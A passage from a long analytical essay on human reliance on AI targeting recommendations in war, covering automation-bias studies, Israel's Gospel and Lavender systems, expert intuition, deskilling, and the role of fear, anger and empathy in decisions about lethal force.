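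The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. In one series of clips, cadets made the wrong decision much more often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, and correct labels did not measurably help them. This is the least reassuring finding, because the software is meant to prevent such mistakes. The researchers had warned the cadets that the labels might be inaccurate, and the cadets could see the stranger for themselves. With only 81 participants, the experiment might also have missed a modest effect.

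Experience may make people less receptive to AI recommendations. In an earlier American study, Hood (2023) found that people who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with more sophisticated algorithms, even though experienced professionals worked more accurately when the software's recommendations were easier to explain.

### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Gaza. Israel's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) points analysts to objects that may have links to armed groups. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system produced 100 in one day during the fighting of May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that he was counting proposed targets, not strikes.

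Lavender identifies people as potential targets. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of it based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), citing intelligence sources, reported that the database had at one stage listed 37,000 potential targets because of their apparent links to Hamas. According to the investigation, which Green Social Thought reposted, commanders gave sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, and officers did not have to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

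Such a check can catch only certain mistakes. The officer may hear a woman's voice and stop if a militant has given his phone to his wife, but will notice nothing if he has given it to his brother. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* cites a Human Rights Watch analysis of methods that can connect a person with an armed group through shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone and address. Displaced civilians change phones and addresses too. The officers described an internal assessment in which roughly one identification in ten was wrong. If that rate applied to the whole list of 37,000, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

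The Israeli military disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that being listed did not make anyone a lawful target. In a June 2024 explanation of its data tools, it said that analysts had to investigate Gospel's suggestions independently and that an authorised officer had to approve them. *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the military repeated in 2026 that highly trained people make the targeting decisions, in response to the documentary *NAZA*. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. Drawing on a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

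The two accounts overlap more than the dispute between them suggests. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls them partially consonant and asks what happened after the machine's initial screening. Twenty seconds could be enough for a final confirmation if other analysts had already studied the person, but if nobody had, the list was in effect the decision. The officers spoke from experience, but anonymously and in small numbers, and practice may have varied between units. The military knows its own procedures, but it has an obvious interest in the answer, and a written procedure does not show how long people spent following it.

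There is less evidence about the American military. Katrina Manson's account of a targeter clicking "accept" is a single example, and the clicks do not show how many of the suggestions were wrong. Israeli practice is also not a reliable guide to American practice. According to GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026), American officials told Manson that Israel had not broken the law of armed conflict but was moving closer to autonomous processes. She also describes a gap between the two countries' standards for civilian harm.

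### Why the experiments and the war reports differ

The most important difference may be what the person can see. The West Point cadets looked at the aircraft and answered before seeing any advice, and the Australian cadets watched the stranger approach, so both groups had their own opinions to defend. The officer in the Lavender account started with the system's output, which was based on a pattern of phone calls and movements that nobody can assess at a glance. Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في حرب الإبادة* (2026) describes a paper by Yagil Levy and a colleague at the Open University of Israel, who argue that even access to the raw intelligence may not help, because the system's reasoning may consist of correlations among millions of variables. The same officer could easily ignore an AI label on a video but approve a score based on phone records.

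Repeated use also affects trust, but an experiment with ten aircraft or twelve clips ends before anyone gets used to the software. Common Dreams quotes an Israeli officer, identified as B., as saying that a person had to verify a target "for just a few seconds". In the original interview, B. said that officers had checked more carefully at first and relaxed once the system seemed to be getting most targets right. This fits what Lyell and Coiera found about accurate systems. If two suggestions in 100 are wrong, a reviewer will see an average of one error in every 50 targets, and she may not recognise it.

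A reviewer may not find out afterwards that a recommendation she approved was wrong. The West Point cadets learned of their mistakes during practice, but an officer who approves a strike on the wrong man may hear only that the bomb hit the intended house. Sylvia (2025) analyses Israel's use of these systems and criticises the lack of post-operation assessments that could have improved it. Without such feedback, a reviewer has no way to calibrate her trust, however good her training was.

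Workload has a similar effect. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, but they did not have 5,000 more waiting or a superior asking why they were so slow. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* notes that commanders would probably want several people to cross-check Gospel's output, which would occupy many of the analysts whose time the system is supposed to save. Laboratory studies outside the military have found that time limits alone affect how people use advice, but a backlog gives people a further reason to approve a recommendation and move on.

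Some quick approvals may not involve trust. If commanders order officers to adopt a list, an officer may approve it in 20 seconds despite doubting the software. When procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to the senior people who wrote the procedures, not to automation bias in the user. A course on automation bias will therefore do little for an officer who is following instructions. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, goes further, arguing that the systems made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If that is right, the individual approvals did more to justify the campaign than to restrain it.

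Commanders also choose how much error to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* explains that a high threshold for identification reduces the risk of killing civilians by mistake, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. The software may be the same in both cases. A commander who accepts a list on which one name in ten is wrong has accepted those errors before anyone reviews the individual names.

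The same is true of the number of civilian deaths a commander will tolerate. Fortune (2024) repeats the report that the Israeli military allowed as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior Hamas operative. In 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant, according to a former Israeli military legal adviser quoted in the NZ Herald. In *Black Box Warfare*, participants became more cautious about AI advice when the expected harm was high. An officer whose orders already permit 15 deaths is much less able to act on that caution.

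Answering a survey also differs from making decisions in a war, because nobody dies and participants know that researchers will read their answers. Shereshevsky and colleagues still described their experiment as a plan in June 2025, more than a year after the Lavender reports, so many of the Israeli participants had probably heard about the scandal over approving an AI's targets too easily. Some may have been more careful than they would be on duty. Fear, exhaustion and anger were also mostly missing, although the result on vengefulness suggests that anger would lead to more approvals.

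Even if reviewers trusted AI recommendations exactly as much as they should, the number of targets would still create a danger. Levy and his colleague calculate that if a system makes 90 per cent fewer errors per target but the number of targets and attacks rises 300-fold, it will produce 30 times as many wrong identifications. Shereshevsky has a related worry about targets that are correctly identified and lawful. The law of war permits but does not require attacks on them, and armies have often left many alone, partly because they could not find or reach them all. Software partly removes that limit. He leaves open whether armies that hate each other would destroy much less without the software or would strike as many targets as their human analysts could find.

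## When is a commander's intuition worth trusting?

A reviewer who has no time to redo the software's analysis can still compare its recommendation with her own intuition. How much that helps depends on how accurate her intuition is. Psychologists know a fair amount about when trained people's intuitions are accurate, and by their criteria some military jobs train intuition far better than others.

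### How fire commanders decide

In the 1980s the US Army wanted software that would help its command staffs make decisions. Textbooks on decision theory described decision-making as listing the options, scoring each on several criteria and picking the highest total. Gary Klein, an American psychologist, doubted that anyone could do this in seconds, so he studied people who often had to decide that quickly. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents. From these accounts, they identified 156 points at which the officers could have acted differently.

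The officers compared two or more options at fewer than 12 per cent of these decision points. At more than 80 per cent, they recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what usually works for that type. Most of the decisions took less than a minute, and the officers rarely felt that they had chosen between alternatives.

Klein called this *recognition-primed decision making*. The commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke or the feel of a roof underfoot, and matches them to a pattern learned over years. According to *Command decisions* (Tissington, 2004), a commander who recognises the pattern knows which cues to watch, what to expect next, which goals are plausible and what action is typical. He then imagines carrying out that action in the present conditions. If it works in imagination, he gives the order. If he foresees a problem, he adjusts the action, and if he cannot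 fix it, he moves on to the next most typical action.

One officer went through the whole sequence in under a minute at a highway overpass, where a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a sign. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined his crew turning her over and saw that this would endanger everyone. A second device had the same drawback, and he could not think of a simple way to adapt it. He settled on a ladder belt, which buckles from behind. Ladder belts are made to fit sturdy firefighters in thick coats, so the woman slipped out of hers and fell into the arms of another crew below. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have secured her with a plain rope, so recognition had led him quickly to a workable plan but not to the best one.

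The expectations matter as much as the plan. In another incident, an officer sprayed water on what looked like the source of a house fire. The water had little effect, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing what was wrong, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the source was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, sound and effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do.

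An officer who recognises a rocket depot herself will also expect to see other signs of one, such as guards or trucks at night, and their absence will bother her. If she instead reads "rocket depot, 85%" on a screen, she gets the conclusion without those expectations, unless she stops to form them.

The study relied on officers' memories and examined how they decided, not whether they were right. Officers deliberated more when they lacked relevant experience. One fire, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local officers had seen. They compared options at 8 of 22 decision points, often in a group, while officers in the other incidents did so at only 10 of 134.

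### The two conditions

Daniel Kahneman had learned to distrust intuition as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He and Klein spent several years looking for the source of their disagreement, and in 2009 they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that they agreed on most of what mattered.

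They treat skilled intuition as recognition, which people can learn under two conditions. The first is a regular environment, in which certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes. The second is enough practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they can learn because better play wins more often in the long run. Stock pickers fail the first condition because prices already reflect any useful public information. Firefighters fail the second when they enter a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding, since hardly anyone has practised in one.

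Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who was good at predicting which patients would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease. An intelligence cell could train itself just as badly if it recorded every man killed in a strike as a militant, because its analysts would see their judgement confirmed each time.

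People cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it is skilled. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, so weak, repetitive evidence can make people very sure. This is a particular danger with data fusion, where three entries on a screen may look like three confirmations of a target when all of them come from the same telephone.

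When a commander's intuition is poor, software may not be any better. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between experts and simple statistical formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas did better in 63, the experts did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Formulas do better where cues are weak because they use the cues consistently, whereas people often judge the same case differently on different days. They also do better in highly predictable tasks, where people fail because their attention lapses. But a useful formula needs many similar cases, a reliable record of how they turned out, and conditions that stay much the same. An enemy who changes tactics can make both the software and the commander's intuition unreliable.

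### Three military jobs

A fire-support officer plans artillery and air strikes for troops in combat. Shells follow physical laws, an observer reports within minutes where they landed, and the officer can practise on a range hundreds of times. If she feels that shells will land too close to her own troops, her commander should listen. She has had much less chance to learn to judge who is inside a building, because she seldom finds out who was there. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule among professionals. The officer may feel equally sure of both judgements, and her colleagues may not notice where her skill ends.

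An air-defence crew works in a fairly regular environment, since missiles and airliners differ in speed, height and path. Real attacks are rare, so the crew depends on simulators, which can give clear feedback after every run. But exercises contain far more attacks than ordinary duty does. Suppose half the unidentified aircraft in training are hostile, but only one in 10,000 is hostile on a sea route full of airliners. The crew will learn to read the cues but also to expect an attack, and under stress that expectation can change how it reads them. After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, the US Navy began a research programme on decisions under stress, and a meeting the following year brought together Klein's school of research.

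A commander deciding whether to start a war has the weakest claim to skilled intuition. Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker, as uncertain but regular enough for skill to matter, and long-term political forecasting with stock picking, which lacks that regularity. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for about fifteen years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. A general may have learned to judge whether a brigade can cross a river at night, but few people start more than one or two wars, and the results take years to appear. Nine months after the Iran war began, people still disagreed about what it had achieved.

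### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

The best-known story in favour of human intuition is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. In September 1983 he was on duty at the centre that monitored early-warning satellites when the computer reported the launch of five American missiles. He telephoned his superiors and said the alarm was false. RFE/RL reports that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as a launch, and that the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

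Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He told RFE/RL of "a funny feeling in my gut". According to the Sun Journal, he also reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so five missiles made no sense. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalls that the alert was suspiciously strong and clear, since a real target would have had to pass 28 or 29 checks. Only the gut feeling is intuition in the strict sense, since the other reasons are arguments he could have explained to a colleague.

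His gut feeling also fails the second of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because nobody had ever practised on a real nuclear attack. Petrov put the odds at 50-50 and said he was never certain. One correct call is also weak evidence of skill. An officer who is right 95 per cent of the time is only 1.9 times as likely to get a single alarm right as one who tosses a coin. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right that night and throughout the Cold War, because no attack came. People also remember Petrov because he was right. If he had wrongly dismissed a real attack, they would cite his case as a warning against trusting gut feelings.

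It is also doubtful that he alone prevented a nuclear war. He could not launch anything, and several higher headquarters would have assessed the warning after him. Some specialists believe that Soviet leaders, with only minutes to decide, would have retaliated. Others point out that Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, and that the leadership would at most have raised its forces' readiness.

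Petrov's judgement was still valuable because he knew what an American attack ought to look like, and the satellite program did not take that into account. He was also willing to tell his superiors that the computer was wrong. An officer reviewing targets can do the same if she knows something the software lacks and has time to think of it.

### What is left for people to judge

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, think that American defence policy relies too much on stories of this kind. In War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, they separate three meanings of intuition. The first is a supposed spiritual access to truth, which no experiment could confirm or refute. The second is the gut feeling that evolution produced, which suited a very different world and often misleads. The third is the expert intuition that Klein studied. Hill and Gerras accept that expert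 intuition can be excellent, but they argue that war seldom offers the predictability, practice and feedback it needs. War also kills many people who make mistakes, whereas a machine can survive an error and learn from it. They conclude that human intuition has no *inherent* advantage over AI, and that researchers should treat it as a standard to beat.

They are right that the superiority of human intuition needs testing. Their point about learning from mistakes is less convincing, because a model can learn from an error it survives only if someone discovers and records the error. If no one finds out who was in the house, neither the software nor the officer can learn from the mistake. The claim of "no inherent advantage" also doesn't settle whether people or software do better at a given task today, and Hill and Gerras accept that expert intuition may turn out to be a lasting human strength.

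In *Prediction and Judgment*, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2022) argue that machine learning makes prediction easier and so makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, much as cheaper flour makes ovens more useful. As Georgia Tech summarises their scheme, a decision consists of data, prediction, judgement and action. By judgement they mean working out what to do given one's goals and values.

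A simplified calculation for the warehouse shows where judgement comes in. Let *p* be the probability that the building is a rocket depot, *B* the benefit of destroying a depot and *H* the harm of hitting the wrong building. A strike does more good than harm, on average, only if:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

If *p* is 85 per cent, *H* must be less than about 5.7 times *B*. If better software raises *p* to 95 per cent, the limit rises to 19 times. No improvement in the software will settle whether hitting a crowded market is five times or fifty times as bad as leaving the rockets where they are. (The law asks more than this, and a strike can kill civilians even when the label is right.)

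Most of this is compatible with Hill and Gerras, who are mainly concerned with who gets the facts right. The studies in which experts did poorly all had answers to check against, such as whether a patient recovered or a prisoner reoffended. There is no such answer for how many deaths a military aim is worth, so those studies cannot show either that software would judge it better or that officers judge it well.

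Keeping prediction and judgement apart is harder. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that the line between them will blur as commanders come to depend on AI, and that even tactical uses can have strategic effects. Prediction and judgement already mix in the cut-off score for listing a building as a possible target, because setting it means weighing the risk of missing a depot against the risk of bombing a market.

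In a passage that OODA Loop quotes, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies to make more predictions without necessarily performing better. They also warn that clear judgement may be scarce in war, and a longer list of candidate targets requires more of it.

### Can a commander tell when judgement runs low?

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), Wood and Rebera argue that good officers can cope with software whose reasoning nobody can inspect. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a reason to hold fire, such as the fact that he is bathing. An experienced officer notices such reasons even when she is not looking for them. Wood and Rebera link this ability to character and trained feelings as well as experience. They think officers can also apply it to the software itself, by learning how a system behaves, much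 as a handler learns to read an animal.

They add that if people could write this ability down as rules, developers would probably already have programmed it. That argument holds for the hand-written programs of the 1970s, but machine learning picks up patterns nobody has written down. Their more practical claim is that an officer can get to know an opaque system. Her intuition about the system, like any other, must meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, so the system must behave consistently and she must find out when it was wrong. Maven's users may get little of either, since the Pentagon has replaced its main language model and users often never learn the truth about a target.

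Wood and Rebera's most original proposal is to treat judgement as a limited resource. Fatigue, overload and emotional stress deplete it, rest restores it, and a veteran uses less of it on a given decision than a novice. They argue that an officer should turn to an opaque system only if she expects to run out of judgement otherwise and has no better option, such as a simpler program or a subordinate with time to spare. They imagine a meter of remaining judgement that runs from 100 down to 0. An officer who has delegated tasks to an opaque system should finish the day close to 0, because any judgement left over means she delegated more than she had to.

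No meter shows how much judgement a reviewer has left, and it is unclear what one would measure. Headquarters could slip test cases with known answers into the queue and see whether reviewers catch fewer wrong recommendations in the tenth hour than in the first. They could also show a reviewer the same case twice, hours apart, and count how often she contradicts herself. Either test would detect a decline in performance, but it would not show that every kind of decision draws on a single store of judgement. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, found an effect close to zero when they repeated a standard experiment in 23 laboratories to test a similar idea, held by many psychologists, that self-control is used up like fuel. The experiment used short tasks and rested volunteers, so it does not cast doubt on fatigue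 after a night without sleep, but it does suggest caution about assuming that judgement is used up in the same way.

The proposal also requires a tired commander to recognise her own fatigue, and there is good reason to think she often won't. Kahneman and Klein describe checking one's own thinking as effortful, and it suffers when a person is busy with other demanding tasks. Her ability to judge her own capacity therefore declines along with that capacity. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) limited volunteers to four, six or eight hours in bed for two weeks. Those on six hours or less ended up performing as badly as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep, but they rated themselves only slightly sleepy and were largely unaware of how far they had declined.

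Wood and Rebera rely on officers to have the honesty and courage to admit their limits, and on superiors to take decisions away from those who cannot. Honesty does not help an officer who sincerely believes she is fine, and in a crisis her superior has probably slept no more than she has. Aiming to finish with 0 left makes matters worse. If her estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, she will run out about half the time with decisions still to make and nothing in reserve for a surprise.

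### Does relying on recommendations weaken the skill to check them?

*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through lack of use. Ringquist and Thompson, both instructors at the US Army's staff school, fear in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) that it will affect moral judgement. They follow Aristotle, who held that people become just by doing just acts. On this view, a commander who keeps deferring to software under time pressure is forming a habit of deferring, even if every recommendation is correct. They acknowledge that ignoring a useful tool would also be imprudent. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not measure whether any commander's judgement has declined.

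Wood and Rebera reply that officers who use opaque systems only as a last resort will keep practising. That may be true, but American commands use Maven every day. Wood and Rebera concede that they have no sure remedy if officers always hand over the same task first, since the skill needed for that task would fade even if officers kept their other skills.

Medicine offers more direct evidence. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the change appeared within months. Because the study compared two periods and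 did not assign doctors at random, differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. The task is similar to an image analyst's, which also involves spotting faint shapes on a screen.

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off some of the aids they normally used. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising that an instrument had failed, which are the skills a person needs to notice that a machine is wrong.

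The military experiments on trust cannot establish whether decision support erodes targeting skill. The West Point cadets made only ten timed decisions, far too few for a skill to fade. Recruits may also be at greater risk than veterans. An analyst who spent ten years finding launchers in raw video could lose some of that skill, but may keep part of it for a long time. An analyst who has only ever approved or rejected the software's detections has had little chance to learn the kind of patterns that Klein's fire officers relied on. Tests that compare people with their own earlier performance would miss this problem because they would find no decline.

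## Does emotion make decisions about force better or worse?

An officer's unease about a warehouse may come from twenty years of looking at such places, from fear, or from a friend's death the day before, and she can't always tell which. People who want machines to do more in war usually point to the harm that frightened and angry soldiers do. Their critics reply that people who feel nothing about killing can do even more harm.

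### Fear and anger in combat

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is unclear, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. It does not get angry or frustrated, and it may avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new facts to what they already expect, which may have contributed to the *Vincennes* disaster. Arkin adds that robots could have better sensors, combine information faster and report soldiers who break the rules.

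Heller (2023), a professor of international law, argues that bias, negative emotion and physical limits distort soldiers' decisions in combat, so the calm, rational soldier whom critics of autonomous weapons have in mind does not exist. He thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers ever have.

Both are writing about autonomous weapons, so only part of their argument applies to systems that advise. With decision support, a person who can feel fear or anger still makes the decision. A reviewer in a distant headquarters has little reason to fear for her own safety, with or without AI. She may still be angry when she reads a target list, even though the software that compiled it feels no anger. A label such as "rocket depot" could even encourage scenario fulfilment by leading her to expect one.

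Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 US Army survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that about 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, Major General Pollock called anger a normal reaction to seeing friends killed and said that troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 10 per cent who said they had mistreated civilians.

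The survey does not show that anger caused the mistreatment. Soldiers who had seen heavy combat were also nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians, as were those who screened positive for a mental health problem, and the three groups surely overlap. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, tried to separate some of these causes in a later survey of 421 soldiers from one brigade. Soldiers with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had about four times the odds of mistreating civilians, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for combat exposure and other factors. Scoring ten points higher on the 45-point combat exposure scale was associated with roughly double the odds. The researchers did not include anger in the model, so anger might also partly reflect how much fighting a soldier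 had seen. Only 28 soldiers in this survey admitted mistreatment, which limits what any such model can show.

Other evidence suggests that aggression plays a separate role. Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013), in *Unethical Battlefield Conduct Reported by Soldiers Serving in the Iraq War*, found a moderate association between aggression and unethical conduct. But aggression is closer to a behaviour than to a feeling, and many angry people never hit anyone.

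Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even after training. Warner and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Halfway through a brigade's 15-month deployment, its leaders held sessions of 60 to 90 minutes in which they discussed clips from films such as *Platoon* with their soldiers. Before the training, 13.6 per cent of the soldiers surveyed said they had damaged property unnecessarily. Afterwards, 5.0 per cent said so, although those surveyed afterwards had seen more of several kinds of combat. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36 to 59 per cent. The researchers could not assign soldiers to the training at random, and some soldiers may have learned which answers their leaders wanted. Still, conduct seems to have improved even though the training did not remove fear or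 anger from the battlefield.

### What anger does to risk-taking

Fear and anger can affect judgement in opposite ways. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), the psychologists Lerner and Keltner found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and chose safer options, while angry people were more optimistic and took more chances. They attribute the difference to a sense of certainty and control, which angry people have and fearful people lack.

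A frightened soldier may still use force. At a checkpoint, for example, shooting at an approaching car may feel like the safest option. An angry commander might make a different mistake, such as overestimating the chance that a strike will go as planned.

The experimental evidence is weaker than it first looked. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated the original experiments with 780 Americans. It confirmed the predicted differences in optimism overall and about positive or ambiguous events, but not about negative events. It also did not confirm the predicted differences in people's preferences between safe and risky options. The unconfirmed predictions matter most for targeting, because killing the wrong person is a negative event and approving a strike is a choice. The study also compared people by their usual tendency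 to feel fear or anger, as a reviewer notes in the record accompanying *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (Chambers, 2024). It is therefore weaker evidence about an officer who has just become angry.

In *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues (2017) made people angry by having them write about an incident that had enraged them and watch a film clip. Participants then pumped up balloons on a computer screen, earning five cents per pump but losing the money for any balloon that burst. In the first experiment, with 106 participants, angry people took more risks than sad or neutral ones. In the second, with 64, anger had no overall effect. Across three experiments, anger increased risk-taking more in men than in women.

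Angry men also earned more than calm men, because the game rewarded people who took more risk than they otherwise would. So anger can improve a decision when someone is too cautious, although an angry person is badly placed to know whether they are. Public Health Post's *How Helpful is Anger when Soldiers Return from Combat?* also notes that anger can energise people and sometimes improve their performance. But the players in the balloon game risked their own winnings, while an officer who acts on an uncertain identification mostly risks other people's lives.

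### Feeling as part of judgement

In *Emotion, Ethics, and Military Virtues* (*Journal of Military Ethics*, 2024), Regan, a law professor, and Mullaney, a naval officer and psychologist, argue that acting ethically means responding with appropriate emotion, and that ethics training should not mainly suppress emotion. They draw on neuroscience and research into how experienced people decide, and connect their argument with Aristotle's account of character. On their view, a soldier who feels reluctant to fire when a child runs into the street may be noticing a moral reason through that feeling, much as Klein's fire officer noticed danger before he could explain it.

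Some of the best-known evidence that people need emotion to reason comes from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who found that brain damage which reduces people's ability to feel emotion also makes them worse at reasoning and making decisions. Zilincik's *The Role of Emotions in Military Strategy* (2022) adds that emotions help people form objectives and pursue them in ways that suit the situation. These are good reasons to doubt that the ideal commander would feel nothing, but they do not establish how much emotion a decision needs or which emotions help. An officer who stays calm while reading a target summary can still feel emotion, so Damasio's finding does not show that calm makes the officer's decisions worse.

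The lawyer Joanna Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, makes a stronger claim for empathy and caution. She accepts that emotion can lead to revenge killings and deliberate cruelty, but argues that empathy and caution restrain violence, especially where it is hard to tell civilians from fighters, and that decisions to kill ought to be difficult. She replies to those who call people too erratic by arguing that opaque AI may be no more predictable. She would allow AI as a tool that extends human judgement.

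Wilson makes philosophical and legal arguments and does not measure how often empathy prevents harm. That would be difficult to measure, because a soldier who holds fire out of pity usually leaves nothing for an investigator to find. The Army surveys contain a little evidence of such restraint. Before the training, 34 of the 397 soldiers said they had seen a comrade mistreat a civilian, and 20 said they had stopped a comrade from doing so. The surveys do not show whether those 20 acted out of pity, discipline or fear of punishment.

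Empathy can also mislead. According to an article in Ethik und Militär, a journal of military ethics, soldiers may identify too closely with some people, hesitate too long or extend their sympathy selectively, but judgement without empathy is just as prone to error. A commander who hears her own soldiers calling for help on the radio, but not the family living next to the target, may approve an air strike out of empathy for the soldiers.

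Anna Greipl, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rupture of the Rationalist Assumption of IHL Decisions*, argues that emotion helps commanders apply the law of armed conflict. To decide whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, a commander has to weigh values that nobody can reduce to numbers, and emotions help people choose between competing values. Greipl therefore rejects the view, common among lawyers, that a good decision-maker applies the rules without emotion. She points out that this view helps the supporters of autonomous weapons, since a machine fits it better than any human does. If she is right, the need for human judgement follows from the law, without any appeal to ethics outside it.

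Greipl is convincing on the need to weigh values, but an angry commander's feelings inform his judgement too. In the earlier warehouse calculation, *H* stood for the harm of hitting the wrong building. Rage at the enemy could lead an officer to set *H* far too low, and better intelligence about the building would not correct that. Greipl's argument therefore needs Regan and Mullaney's condition that the emotion be appropriate. She suggests a use for software here, citing research on systems that help people notice and regulate their emotions.

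### Killing without passion

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz agree that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage, but argue that supporters of autonomous weapons overlook colder atrocities, in which officials sort people into categories and have them killed methodically. Their examples range from colonial wars to the Nazi camps, though they stress that they do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide.

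The closest example to modern targeting is the American war in Vietnam. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara tried to manage the war through data, and the number of enemy dead became a measure of success. This gave troops a reason to count as many people as possible as enemies, and anyone in ordinary Vietnamese clothes could become a suspect.

Renic and Schwarz explain such killing with three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman described in 1973. In authorisation, someone in charge approves the violence, so subordinates no longer feel that the choice is theirs. In routinisation, the work becomes a series of small tasks, and people concentrate on doing each one well. In dehumanisation, people see the victims as members of a category rather than as individuals. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to intensify all three, because operators will defer to a machine that seems to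 know more than they do, will have only seconds to respond and will see people as data.

They find the same processes in the American drone programme. An intelligence source said that a hunted man became "just a 'selector' to an analyst", and that staff stopped using his name. Barack Obama recalled having to remind those involved that "this isn't target practice". The programme supports the claim that a system can dull moral feeling, but because people made the decisions, it leaves open how much AI adds. In Tank, Schwarz extends the argument to decision support systems such as Lavender and Gospel, which she believes erode restraint by putting speed and scale first. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) combines Kelman's account with the fear of moral deskilling.

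Systematic procedures also protect civilians. A no-strike list works because staff follow it regardless of how they feel that day. Renic and Schwarz accept that armies and the laws of war depend on systems, and object only when classification and optimisation take priority over everything else. It is hard to say exactly when a headquarters reaches that point, though a daily quota of targets would be a warning sign.

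Arkin shares some of their concerns. He warns that technology which keeps soldiers far from their victims makes "numbed killing" possible, and he lists pressure for a high body count among the causes of war crimes. He then says that motives such as revenge are alien to AI. But his list of reasons why people kill civilians includes the belief that it helps the war effort. That belief is a calculation rather than an emotion, and a commander can act on it through software that has no emotions by choosing the objectives and cut-off scores.

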